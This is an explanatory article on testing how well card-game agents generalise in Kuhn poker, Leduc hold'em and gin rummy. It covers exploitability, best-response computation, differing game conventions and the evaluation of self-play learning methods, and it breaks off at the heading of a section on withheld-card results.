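# Testing generalisation with small hidden-information card games: Leduc poker, gin rummy and their pitfalls

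## The games, and what a test of generalisation can vary

Artificial intelligence researchers have long used card games with hidden cards as a test bed. They train a learning program, or agent, by self-play, in which it plays many hands against current or past copies of itself and shifts towards the choices that earned more. Generalisation here means playing well under conditions that training did not include, such as card combinations the agent never held, an opponent with unfamiliar habits, or a bigger deck. Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, two miniature forms of poker, are small enough for a computer to solve completely, but gin rummy, which uses a full deck, is too large.

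An agent in self-play meets only the situations and opponents that its training produces, so a good training score is weak evidence of how well it will handle others. Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) encountered this problem with gin rummy in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*. Agents of the kind they trained beat a random player more than 99 percent of the time and tie copies of themselves, but neither result shows how good they are. A fixed rule-based player that the agents never trained against beat them all, winning 70 to 99 percent of games.

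When the range of opponents narrows, so does the range of situations an agent meets. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) counts 574 distinct decision points that came up in Leduc hold'em when the players chose at random, and 120 when they played competently. An agent whose training partners have become competent therefore gets little practice at some 450 decision points, which it may face as soon as it plays a weak opponent.

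Card games with fixed rules make generalisation practical to study. Every hand ends in an exact payoff, so nobody has to judge whether the agent did well. The experimenter can also change one rule, such as the number of raises allowed, and keep the rest the same. Because cards are hidden, a player has to do something chess doesn't require, which is to infer the opponent's cards from their actions while keeping the opponent from doing the same. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the second requirement with rock, paper, scissors, where a player who always picks rock loses to anyone who notices.

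### The rules

In Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, the deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts an ante of one chip into the pot and receives one card; the third card stays out of play. *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games* (2021) describes the betting. Player 1 checks (adds nothing) or bets one chip. After a bet, Player 2 either folds, which gives Player 1 the pot, or calls by matching the chip. After a check, Player 2 checks or bets, and if Player 2 bets, Player 1 has to fold or call. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins the pot.

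Bluffing is profitable even in this game. Suppose Player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet. The pot is three chips and a call costs one. If the bettor holds the jack with probability *p*, calling gains 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 chips on average compared with folding. If Player 1 bets only with the king, *p* is zero, so the queen should always fold and the king never wins an extra chip. If Player 1 bets the jack as often as the king, *p* is one half and the queen should always call. One bet with the jack for every three with the king makes *p* exactly a quarter, so calling and folding are equally good and Player 2 cannot exploit the bluffs. Good play in these games often depends on getting such proportions right, so a policy has to be able to randomise.

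*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2005) introduced Leduc hold'em to keep the strategic elements of Texas hold'em in a game of manageable size. The deck has six cards, two each of jack, queen and king. Each player antes one chip and receives one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up one public card, and a second round of betting follows. Bets and raises are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most two bets and raises combined per round. A private card that pairs the public card wins; otherwise the higher rank wins, and equal ranks split the pot (*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, 2026). Each player can put in at most 1 + 2×2 + 4×2 = 13 chips, the sum that *Pgx* (2023), a collection of fast game simulators, gives for its version.

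In a sample hand of Leduc poker, Player 1 has a jack and Player 2 a queen. Player 1 bets 2 and Player 2 calls, which makes the pot 6. The public card is a king. Player 1, who now holds the worst possible hand, bets 4, and Player 2 must pay 4 for a chance at a pot of 10. The cards Player 2 cannot see are two jacks, a queen and a king. If Player 1 would have bet this way with any of them, calling gains 10 chips against either jack, 3 against the queen (half of a 14-chip pot, less the 4 paid) and −4 against the king, which averages 4.75 chips better than folding. If Player 1 would have bet this way only with a queen or a king, the average is −0.5 and Player 2 should fold. Player 2's best decision therefore depends on Player 1's strategy, even though Player 2's card, the public card and the betting are the same in both cases.

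Gin rummy has no betting. *Knocking in the Game of Gin Rummy* (Maravich, Neller and Neller, 2021) gives a full set of rules. Each player receives ten cards from a 52-card deck, and the dealer turns one more face up to start the discard pile. On each turn, a player draws either the top discard or an unseen card from the stock, then discards one card. Players try to collect melds, which are sets of three or four cards of one rank or runs of three or more consecutive cards in one suit. No card may belong to two melds. Cards outside any meld are called deadwood and count at face value, with aces worth 1 and court cards worth 10.

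A player whose deadwood comes to 10 points or less after discarding may knock, which ends the hand. The opponent may then lay off spare cards onto the knocker's melds to reduce their deadwood, and the knocker scores the difference between the two totals. Knocking with no deadwood is called gin and earns a 25-point bonus. But if the opponent's deadwood is equal or lower, the opponent undercuts the knocker and scores the difference plus 25.

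One example from Maravich and colleagues is a hand with the two, three and four of hearts, the other three twos, the jack, queen and king of spades, and the eight of diamonds. Nine cards are in melds and the deadwood is 8. The player can knock now, or wait for one of the three cards (ace or five of hearts, ten of spades) that would complete gin. Knocking earns 12 points if the opponent has 20 points of deadwood, but loses 28 if the opponent has 5. As in the Leduc hand, the choice depends on cards the player cannot see, and the evidence about them is what the opponent has picked up and discarded.

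### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, an information set is the collection of all situations that a player cannot tell apart because they differ only in what is hidden from that player. In the sample hand, Player 2 faces one information set containing four situations, one for each card Player 1 might hold. A policy, or strategy, gives the probability of each legal action at every information set. It cannot have Player 2 call against the jack and fold against the king, because both situations belong to the same information set.

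A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given fixed policy. Player 2's best response includes calling if Player 1 bets with every hand, and folding if Player 1 is the cautious one. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

The games here are two-player and zero-sum, meaning that one player wins exactly what the other loses. In such games, an equilibrium policy earns on average at least a fixed amount, the value of the game, against any opponent, including those nobody thought to test. Exploitability, the standard measure of a policy's worst case, is how far its average winnings fall below that value against a best response, and is zero at equilibrium. Against a weak player, however, some other policy may earn a good deal more than an equilibrium policy.

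Self-play does not lead to equilibrium by itself. In rock, paper, scissors, an agent that keeps learning to beat its latest copy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and Kelidari and colleagues warn of the same circling in card games. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is a form of self-play that avoids the trap by keeping accounts. On each pass through the game it works out, for every action at every information set, how much better that action would have done than the current policy, weighted by how often chance and the opponent would bring the player to that point. This difference is the regret, and the algorithm adds it to a running total *R*. The next policy then plays each action *a* at information set *I* in proportion to its positive total:

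$$\pi^{t+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max(R^{t}(I,a),\,0)}{\sum_{b}\max(R^{t}(I,b),\,0)}$$

With running totals of 3 for raising, 1 for calling and −2 for folding, the agent raises three times in four, calls once in four and never folds. If no total is positive, it picks at random. The policy may keep changing from pass to pass, but its average over all passes approaches equilibrium. According to Schmid and colleagues, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of passes, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many passes.

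CFR in this form keeps a separate entry for each information set and visits them all, so it does not generalise, and in a small game it does not need to. A learner has to generalise when it replaces the table with a model, usually a neural network, that must produce answers for information sets it did not see in training. *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (Milec, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient-boosted decision trees instead, fitting them to a table of self-play results and then using them to fill in the rest of the game.

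### How large the games are

Calculating the size of Leduc by hand shows what a single "situation" is. A betting round with at most two bets has six decision points and five ways of ending without a fold. In the first round a player may hold any of six cards, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 information sets. In the second round there are five possible betting histories from the first, six decision points, six private cards and five remaining public cards, which gives 5 × 6 × 6 × 5 = 900. The total is 936, or 468 for each player. Kuhn poker has four decision points and three cards, which gives 12 information sets. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) lists the same totals for both games, and *NashPG* (2025) gets its counts from a program in OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games, that goes through the whole game tree.

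Gin rummy has too many information sets for a machine to visit them all. *RLCard*, DATA Lab's toolkit for card-game research, puts the number at around 10^52. At a billion per second, visiting each one once would take about 10^43 seconds.

| Game | Cards in deck | Private cards each | Information sets | Hands the opponent may hold after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 3 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
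| Leduc hold'em | 6 | 1 | 936 | 5 |
| Gin rummy | 52 | 10 | about 10^52 | about 1.1 billion |

Researchers who use equilibrium methods in gin rummy apply them to part of the game. In *A Heuristic Evaluation Function for Hand Strength Estimation in Gin Rummy*, Patel, Perez and Blum used CFR to develop the knocking strategy and a hand-strength formula to choose discards.

### One name, several games

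Some papers use the name "Leduc" for games that differ from the one described above. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, play with all 52 cards, replace the equal antes with forced bets of 1 and 2 chips, and let suits break ties, so no pot is split. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) keeps the usual stakes but uses thirteen ranks in two suits. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (2020) uses three cards of each rank. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) keeps the usual six cards but typically sets the bet at 2 chips in both rounds, which lowers the most a player can lose from 13 chips to 9.

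Scores from these games are on different scales. Exploitability is measured in chips per hand, and a loss of a tenth of a chip is a smaller share of the largest possible loss when that maximum is 13 chips than when it is 9. The unit can also differ. PettingZoo's *Leduc Hold'em*, a wrapper around the RLCard version that many reinforcement learning projects use, pays out half the chips raised.

Counts of game situations vary even where the rules agree. Milec and colleagues give Leduc 9,451 nodes (points in the game tree), while *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* gives 9,457. Treating the deal of the two private cards as two chance events instead of one produces this difference of six, which is harmless. Ignoring suits, which never affect who wins in the six-card game, has a larger effect, reducing the 936 information sets to 288. This is harmless for solving the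 game but matters a good deal for a test of generalisation, because an experimenter who withholds the jack of spades and trains on the jack of hearts has withheld nothing that affects play.

A coarser encoding can also discard information that affects play. In *Pgx*, as in PettingZoo, the agent's input includes its own card, the public card and the chips each player has put in, but not the order of the bets. Two different betting sequences can therefore look the same. In one, both players check the first round, then Player 1 bets and Player 2 raises in the second. In the other, Player 1 bets, Player 2 raises and Player 1 calls in the first round, then Player 1 checks and Player 2 bets in the second. Both sequences leave Player 1 with 5 chips in and Player 2 with 9. They suggest quite different hands for Player 2, but only the list of legal actions, if the agent gets one, distinguishes them.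 Some of the agent's exploitability may therefore come from the missing information rather than from poor learning.

The rules and rewards of gin rummy also vary between sources. Maravich and colleagues use bonuses of 25 points for gin and for an undercut, while Pagat's *Gin Rummy*, a reference page on the rules, lists 20 for gin and 10 for an undercut. A smaller undercut bonus makes a risky knock more attractive, so the better policy changes too. Pagat also describes Oklahoma gin, in which the first upturned card sets the limit for knocking. In PettingZoo's *Gin Rummy*, a knock earns 0.5 and gin earns 1 whatever the margin, while RLCard's own default for a knock is 0.2.

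*Valet* (Goadrich, Morenville and Piette, 2026) compares the main software frameworks and finds that no card game appears in all of them, and that shared games often differ in rules or conventions between frameworks. It provides a set of 21 games, including Leduc, with the rules fixed in a common description language. Until more people adopt such a standard, anyone comparing results from two papers has to check that the deck, stakes and encoding match.

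### What can change between training and test

An experimenter can change the cards and situations the agent meets, the opponent, the rules or the deck, or the way the game is presented, and each change exposes a different weakness.

Changing the cards tests whether the agent has learned something about hands in general or has memorised answers. Leduc has only 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible deals. A training run of any length goes through all of them many times, so the experimenter has to withhold some combinations. Gin rummy has nearly 16 billion possible ten-card hands, and practically every test deal is new. But a new deal from the same shuffled deck comes from the same process as the training deals. Success on it does not show that the agent can cope with situations produced by a different process, which is what "out of distribution" means.

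Changing the opponent shows how much a policy depends on the habits of its training partners. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses Leduc players with fixed habits, including a "maniac" that raises 95 percent of the time and a "calling station" that only calls. Eight of these players are used in training, and twelve others only in testing. The twelve combine or perturb the styles seen in training, so they test generalisation to new players more than to new kinds of player.

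A new opponent also brings new situations, which makes a poor result hard to interpret. Against the maniac, most pots are large by the second round. An agent that loses may have misjudged the maniac, or it may never have learned to play large pots. To tell which, one can look at the agent's choices at information sets that training covered.

Changing the rules or the deck tests whether what was learned holds beyond one game. What the test shows depends on what is supposed to carry over. A policy for six-card Leduc has no entry for a nine, so it can play thirteen-rank Leduc only if its input has room for the extra ranks. Many studies test the learning method instead. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model rewrite the code of CFR, scored the candidates on four games including two-player Leduc, and then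 ran the winner on games it had not been tuned on, such as three-player Leduc. The winning algorithm still solves each new game from scratch, so its success is evidence about the algorithm, not evidence that a policy from one game would work in another. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, carry over a procedure in which a language model turns the written rules of a new game into a program and a conventional search method plans with it.

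Finally, a test can change only how the game is presented. Swapping hearts and spades throughout gin rummy, or describing the hand in words instead of a grid of zeros and ones, leaves the equilibria unchanged. If play gets worse and nothing else has changed, the fault lies in how the agent reads the game. The gin rummy prompt in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025), however, gives the non-dealer eleven cards and has that player begin with a discard, a variant that Pagat also records. Comparing an agent given this prompt with one trained on the ten-card deal would therefore mix a change of wording with a change of rules. An option in PettingZoo's gin rummy changes only the presentation. It adds a row to the agent's grid marking the unknown cards, which Kelidari and colleagues, who use the same environment, describe as the cards in the opponent's hand or the stock,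 without distinguishing between the two. The agent could already work these out by elimination from the other rows, so the option reveals nothing hidden.

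## Measuring the worst case: best response and exploitability

A match against one opponent doesn't show how the agent would do against another. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, an experimenter can find the agent's worst-case result against any opponent by computing a best response to the agent's policy and measuring how much that response wins. The computation covers every deal and every sequence of bets, so the result has no sampling error and includes situations that self-play rarely or never produced.

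Players normally swap seats between hands, so an agent needs a policy π₁ for acting first and a policy π₂ for acting second. The value of the game differs between the seats. In Kuhn poker it is −1/18 of a chip per hand for the first player (*v*₁) and +1/18 for the second (*v*₂). In Leduc, *AlphaExploitem* gives about −0.0856 and +0.0856. Let *B*₂(π₁) be what a best response in the second seat earns against π₁, and *B*₁(π₂) what a best response in the first seat earns against π₂. The exploitability of each policy is then

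$$e_1(\pi_1)=B_2(\pi_1)-v_2,\qquad e_2(\pi_2)=B_1(\pi_2)-v_1$$

In a zero-sum game *v*₁ and *v*₂ add up to zero, so they cancel when one averages over the seats:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\frac{e_1(\pi_1)+e_2(\pi_2)}{2}=\frac{B_1(\pi_2)+B_2(\pi_1)}{2}$$

The cancellation is useful in practice because nobody knows the value of a large poker game, and the averaged figure can be computed without it, as Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) note in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*.

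### How to compute a best response

The agent's policy stays fixed while the program searches for the best replies from the other seat. The program starts at the beginning of the hand and keeps a weight for each card the agent might hold. The weight is the probability that the agent was dealt that card, multiplied by the probability that it would have taken all its actions so far if it held that card. Johanson and colleagues call these weights reach probabilities.

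At each point where the hand ends, the program multiplies the payoff for every possible hidden card by that card's weight and adds up the results. It then works backwards to the start of the game. Where the responder acts, the program keeps the action with the highest total. Where the agent acts or chance deals a card, it adds the totals of the branches, which are already weighted. The total at the start of the game is the value of the best response.

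Suppose Player 1 holds the queen in Kuhn poker and Player 2 follows the equilibrium. After a check, Player 2 always bets the king and bets the jack one time in three. If Player 1 checks and Player 2 bets, the jack has a weight of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and the king has a weight of 1/2. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for a total of 2/6 − 2/2 = −2/3. Folding loses the ante against either card, for a total of −1/6 − 1/2 = −2/3. A program that weighted the two cards equally would value calling at 0 and folding at −1, because it would ignore that Player 2 bets the king more often than the jack.

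Player 2 may also check, which happens only with the jack. That branch has a weight of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and wins Player 1 one chip. Checking the queen is therefore worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. Betting it is worth 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, because the jack folds and the king calls. The best response is to check. The program has to work out how Player 1 will answer a bet before it can calculate the value of checking.

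The responder must choose one action for the whole information set. A program that picks the best action for each hidden card separately computes the winnings of a player who can see the opponent's cards, which makes policies look more exploitable than they are.

Computing an exact best response takes a moment in Leduc, but the size of the game tree makes it difficult in larger games. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 game states, and Johanson and colleagues estimate that visiting each one once would take ten years at three billion a second. They made the computation feasible by going through the public part of the game, meaning the bets and the face-up cards, and handling all the private hands at each point together. The opponent's reach probabilities are the same whichever hand the responder holds, so the program can look them up once and use them for up to 1,326 hands. They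 saved more time, while keeping the result exact, by sorting hands by strength, treating equivalent suits as one, and splitting the work between processors.

### Example 1: a player who always bets and calls

If an opponent bets at every opportunity and calls every bet, whatever their card, every hand goes to a showdown for 2 chips each unless the other player folds.

An equilibrium player in the second seat faces a bet every time. With the jack it folds and loses 1 chip. With the queen it calls one time in three. The bettor is equally likely to have the jack or the king, so calling breaks even on average, and folding the other two times loses an average of 2/3 of a chip. With the king it calls and wins 2. Averaged over the three cards, it wins (−1 − 2/3 + 2)/3 = 1/9 of a chip per hand.

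The result is the same from the first seat. Kuhn poker has many equilibria for Player 1, one for each bluffing rate α between 0 and 1/3. Player 1 bets the jack with probability α and the king with probability 3α. Player 1 always checks the queen, then calls a bet with probability 1/3 + α. Against the constant bettor, the jack earns an average of −1 − α, the queen −(2/3 − α) and the king 2. The α terms cancel, so the average over the three cards is again 1/9.

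A best response never folds the queen, because the opponent's bet carries no information, so calling breaks even while folding loses the ante. It also never bets the jack, since this opponent calls every bluff. It earns (−1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1/3 of a chip per hand in either seat. The equilibrium player earns only a third as much because it folds some of its queens to guard against opponents who bet more selectively, and in the first seat it may also lose chips by bluffing with the jack.

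### Seats and units

The constant bettor loses 1/3 in both seats, but its exploitability differs because the seats have different values. In the second seat it is 1/3 + 1/18 = 7/18, and in the first it is 1/3 − 1/18 = 5/18. The average is 1/3, and the sum is 2/3.

Both the average and the sum are in common use. The OpenSpiel library reports the sum, called NashConv. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) halves OpenSpiel's number, but other papers don't, so a policy can look twice as exploitable in one paper as in another. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) contains both versions, dividing by two in its definition but not in the formula in an appendix about its software. Its scores must be averages, because they reach a maximum of 1, the most a player can lose in the games it uses, while the sum would go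 up to 2.

Units cause similar trouble. Poker researchers often report results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets in Texas hold'em, or in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). Kuhn and Leduc have antes instead of blinds, so each author has to decide what a big blind means there. Schmid and colleagues equate it with one chip in both games, so 1 mbb/h is a thousandth of a chip per hand. *AlphaExploitem* switches between chips and big blinds without giving a conversion, but the unit can be worked out from its results for one Leduc opponent. This "folder" folds 95 percent of the time and loses 1.093 units a hand to a best response. A player who folds loses the one-chip ante, so the unit must be a chip. An author who used the 2-chip opening bet as the unit would report half that loss for the same play.

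Under these conventions, a paper could report a Leduc policy's exploitability of 0.078 chips as 0.078, 78, 0.156 or 156.

### Example 2: a flawed policy that ties with equilibrium

An agent can break even against an equilibrium policy and still be exploitable, as Kuhn poker shows. Suppose Player 2 follows the equilibrium except that it always calls a bet when holding the queen, where the equilibrium calls one time in three.

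Against an equilibrium Player 1, the extra calls cost nothing. Such a player bets one jack for every three kings, which makes calling and folding with the queen equally good, so Player 1 still gets −1/18 a hand. If the bluffing rate α is zero, Player 1 never opens with a bet, and the faulty decision doesn't come up.

A best response does better. The table gives the average result, in chips, of each opening action against the flawed Player 2, assuming Player 1 plays the rest of the hand as well as possible.

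| Player 1's card | Check | Bet | Best opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −2 | Check |
| Queen | −1/3 | −1/2 | Check |
| King | 7/6 | 3/2 | Bet |

With the jack, Player 1 checks and loses the ante, because Player 2 now always calls a bluff and a called bluff loses 2. With the queen, Player 1 still averages −1/3, as worked out earlier, because Player 2 can't also hold the queen. With the king, a bet wins 1 when the jack folds and 2 when the queen calls, which averages 3/2. A check wins 2 when the jack bluffs and 1 otherwise, which averages 7/6, so Player 1 bets. The best response therefore averages (−1 − 1/3 + 3/2)/3 = +1/18. Player 1's result has risen from −1/18 to +1/18, so the policy's exploitability in this seat is 1/9 of a chip.

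Against the correct Player 2, betting and checking the king are both worth 7/6, and betting and checking the jack are both worth −1, which explains the tie. Where an equilibrium policy mixes two actions, both do equally well against an equilibrium opponent, so playing them in the wrong proportions loses nothing in that match. Against such an opponent, a player loses value only through outright blunders, such as calling with the jack.

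A strategy that breaks even against an equilibrium player can still lose heavily to a best response. *AlphaExploitem* includes two such opponents for Kuhn poker. The "nit" bets and calls only with the king. The Kuhn version of the "maniac" bets every jack and king and calls every bet with the queen. Both break even against an equilibrium player over the two seats, but lose a quarter of a chip per hand to a best response.

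Caen and colleagues provide an equivalent example in Leduc, although they didn't set out to. They made twelve test opponents from an equilibrium policy by skewing its probabilities only at the information sets where it mixes. The opponents' exploitability ranges from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds a hand. Over 9,000 hands against each of them, the equilibrium policy scored between −0.047 and +0.041, about as close to zero as its score of −0.037 against a copy of itself. This is expected, as the argument above implies, because the actions whose probabilities were skewed have equal expected value against an equilibrium opponent. Breaking even with an equilibrium opponent therefore does not show that a policy is sound, since even the opponent with an exploitability of 1.26 would have passed that test.

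### Early results for standard methods

In 2021, Schmid and colleagues used exact exploitability to check how well common learning and search methods handle hidden cards. Tabular Q-learning and DQN estimate how much each action will earn and choose the action with the highest estimate; Q-learning keeps its estimates in a table and DQN in a neural network. A2C, a policy-gradient method, adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, making an action more likely when it turned out better than expected. Information-set Monte Carlo tree search runs when the player has to act. It repeatedly picks hidden cards that fit what the player knows, simulates the rest of the hand, and favours the actions that have done well. The table gives the lowest exploitability found for each method and, for comparison, the exploitability of a player who folds to every bet.

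| Method | Kuhn (mbb/h) | Leduc (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 52 | 78 |
| DQN | about 250 | about 900 |
| Tabular Q-learning | about 250 | about 1,300 |
| Information-set tree search | not tested | 465 |
| Always folds to a bet | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A player who checks whenever possible and folds to every bet loses exactly one ante per hand, or 1,000 mbb/h, to a best response. In Leduc, Q-learning lost more than this and DQN only slightly less.

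Part of the problem is that a method that always picks the action with the highest estimate can't randomise. Checking the deterministic policies in Kuhn one by one shows that none has an exploitability below 1/6 of a chip, or 167 mbb/h. A Player 2 who never randomises either calls every bet with the queen or folds to every bet with it, and in both cases a best response earns at least 1/6 of a chip. The same minimum holds with the seats reversed. No amount of training could therefore have removed about two thirds of the 250 mbb/h that Q-learning and DQN scored. A2C can randomise, and it scored 52 mbb/h, well below the deterministic minimum.

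For the tree search, Schmid and colleagues varied the number of simulations per decision, an exploration setting, and the method for turning search statistics into a policy. The lowest exploitability was 1,738 mbb/h with 10 simulations, 1,094 with 100, 601 with 1,000 and 465 with 10,000, so each tenfold increase helped less than the one before. Turning the search counts into probabilities gives a mixed policy, but at 10,000 simulations it worked no better than taking the most visited action. Mixing helps only if the proportions are right, and nothing makes the proportions from separate searches at different information sets consistent with each other.

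These results supported the common belief that ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play is a poor way to learn games with hidden information. A2C's results fit that belief less well than the others, and later work suggests that A2C could have done better still.

### The re-evaluation of policy-gradient methods

This belief had led researchers to build neural-network versions of algorithms that provably approach equilibrium. Fictitious play repeatedly trains a best response to the average of all earlier policies. Double oracle keeps a growing pool of policies, computes an equilibrium mixture of them, and trains a best response to that mixture. Other methods adapt CFR. Rudolph and colleagues (ICLR 2026) suspected that much of this complexity was unnecessary and that simpler policy-gradient methods had done worse in earlier comparisons because they were poorly tuned.

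Their suspicion came from the success of one such method, magnetic mirror descent (MMD). At each information set, MMD takes as its next policy the π that makes the following sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,q(a)\;-\;\alpha\,D(\pi,\rho)\;-\;\frac{D(\pi,\pi_t)}{\eta}$$

Here *q*(*a*) is the estimated value of action *a*, π<sub>t</sub> is the current policy, η is a step size, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one policy is from another. The first term favours actions with higher estimated values. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy ρ, usually one that picks at random, and α (unrelated to the bluffing rate in Kuhn) sets the strength of the pull. The third limits how far the policy can move in one step. The last two terms damp the cycling that can occur in self-play in games such as rock, paper, scissors. PPO, a standard policy-gradient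 method, and its relative PPG contain counterparts of all three terms, including an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. Rudolph and colleagues saw no obvious reason why PPO or PPG should do much worse than MMD.

To find out, they needed games that were larger than Leduc but still allowed an exact best response. They chose liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player, and versions of tic-tac-toe and three-by-three Hex in which players don't see each other's moves. Tic-tac-toe and Hex each have a classical variant, where a player who tries an occupied cell must choose again, and an "abrupt" variant, where that player loses the turn. The five games have between 6 million and 27 million information sets, compared with 936 in Leduc. On a 24-core machine, their program computes a best response in 11 to 47 seconds, while OpenSpiel's ran out of memory on all five.

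The study compared seven algorithms. MMD, PPO and PPG were the generic policy-gradient methods, while R-NaD is a less standard one previously used for the board game Stratego. NFSP represented fictitious play, PSRO represented double oracle, and ESCHER represented the CFR family. Each algorithm trained on each game with 50 combinations of settings and three random seeds, for 10 million steps a run. The five best combinations for each algorithm on each game were then run with ten new seeds each, to reveal any that had done well by luck. That makes 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs, 7,000 in all.

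The three generic methods, MMD, PPO and PPG, had the lowest exploitability and were roughly level. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly apart from some successful runs in classical dark Hex, and ESCHER was not competitive in any game. Results from direct matches between selected policies were consistent with this ranking. With 1 point at stake, MMD beat NFSP by 0.09 to 0.30 points per game and PSRO by 0.28 to 0.49, while the margins among MMD, PPO and PPG were at most 0.03.

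The size of the entropy bonus explains much of why earlier studies reached a different verdict. In Rudolph and colleagues' runs, coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, but the defaults in seven popular libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. Those defaults suit single-player tasks, where one action is usually best and randomness lowers the score. Anyone who ran PPO with them in a game that requires bluffing would have concluded that the method didn't work. A small entropy bonus may also explain the A2C result from 2021. Schmid and colleagues tried different learning rates, network sizes and numbers of updates, but they don't list the size of an entropy bonus among the settings they varied.

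The policy-gradient agents were still far from equilibrium. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their MMD code, a trained opponent won about 0.14 per game against it in classical phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex. A version of CFR that stores every information set in a table reduced exploitability to about 0.001 or less in both games. The study therefore ranks learning methods under one budget, and the ranking may depend on that budget because all of the algorithms still seemed to be improving at 10 million steps. Four of the five games also resemble each other, and each rival family had only one representative, although PSRO alone has many later variants. Rudolph and colleagues also tuned methods they expected to lose. To address this, they published every run, and when they gave PSRO a wider range of training lengths, its results got worse.

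The study weakens the case for expecting more specialised methods to beat a PPO baseline. It also bears on how well a Leduc score measures generalisation. Most of the 24 earlier papers that Rudolph and colleagues list measured exact exploitability in Leduc, and none did so in a game with more than 24,576 information sets. An agent visits each information set in Leduc many times, and a low score requires precise probabilities at only a few hundred of them, which the agent could have memorised. In abrupt dark Hex, an agent that meets at most one information set per step can't see more than 10 million of the game's 27 million during training, and it will see far fewer because the opening positions recur. If its exploitability is still low, it must be playing reasonably in many positions it has never met.

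### What exploitability leaves out

A best response knows the agent's exact probabilities at every information set, and few real opponents come close to that. Two policies with equal exploitability can also have opposite weaknesses. The Player 2 in the second example, who always calls with the queen, has an exploitability of 1/9. So does a Player 2 who calls with the queen only one time in nine and otherwise follows the equilibrium. The first loses to an opponent who never bluffs and the second to one who bluffs a lot. If Player 1 bets every jack and every king, the frequent caller does better than the reluctant one by 8/27 of a chip per hand. If Player 1 bets only the king, the reluctant caller does better by 4/27. Exploitability therefore can't be used to predict which of them will cope better with new opponents, because that depends on who the opponents are.

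Johanson and colleagues computed the exploitability of more than three dozen Texas hold'em strategies and found that the less exploitable ones did not always do better in tournaments. Rudolph and colleagues observe, however, that in complex games a strategy with low but nonzero exploitability still tends to win reliably.

Exploitability also does not measure how much an agent wins from weak players. The equilibrium policy has zero exploitability, yet it won only a third of the available winnings from the constant bettor. Its share in Leduc varies widely with the opponent. *AlphaExploitem* reports that it wins 0.64 chips a hand out of a possible 1.47 from a player who always calls, 0.37 out of 2.37 from the maniac, and 0.03 out of 0.60 from a very cautious player. An agent that adjusts to its opponents can earn more than the equilibrium policy from all three while being more exploitable, so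 ranking the two by exploitability alone would put the less profitable one first.

Exploitability is also harder to measure for an agent that adapts, because the calculation requires a single fixed policy. If the agent's choices depend on earlier hands, it has a different policy after each history, and we can infer little about the others from a best response to one. Search programs have a milder version of this problem because they can choose differently in the same situation. Schmid and colleagues addressed it by running a separate search at every information set, treating the collected results as one policy, and averaging the exploitability of five policies built this way. This is feasible in a game the size of Leduc, but gin rummy is too large for computing an exact best response even to a fixed policy, and a counter-strategy found by search or learning gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

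## Withholding cards and situations from training

An experimenter can test whether an agent has done more than memorise its answers in Leduc by removing every training sample that contains a chosen card combination, such as a jack in hand with a king on the board. After training, the experimenter computes exploitability in the full game, where a best-responding opponent can also exploit mistakes on the missing hands. Milec and colleagues ran this test on Deep CFR, a neural-network version of counterfactual regret minimisation, and on two variants of their own.

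### How Deep CFR works

Tabular CFR must visit a situation to update the policy there, as *DREAM* (2020) notes. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018) replaced the table with neural networks in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*.

On each iteration, the program plays through a sample of hands. It tries every action when the player in training has to act, but samples one possibility for each opponent action and for the deal. From these hands it estimates the regret for each action at each information set it reaches, and stores the estimates in a large buffer. It then trains a regret network from scratch on the buffer to predict regrets from the player's own card, the public card and the betting. The program computes the next policy from these predictions by the same rule as in ordinary CFR. After the last iteration, another network learns the average of all the policies used, because the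 average is the policy that approaches equilibrium.

Milec and colleagues sampled 1,500 hands per iteration in their Leduc runs, enough for each of the 120 possible deals to come up about a dozen times if none were withheld.

Their variants replace the single regret network with a separate small model for each of Leduc's 36 betting sequences, so each model only maps cards to regrets. One variant uses splines (curves made of polynomial pieces) and the other uses decision trees.

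### The withheld-card results

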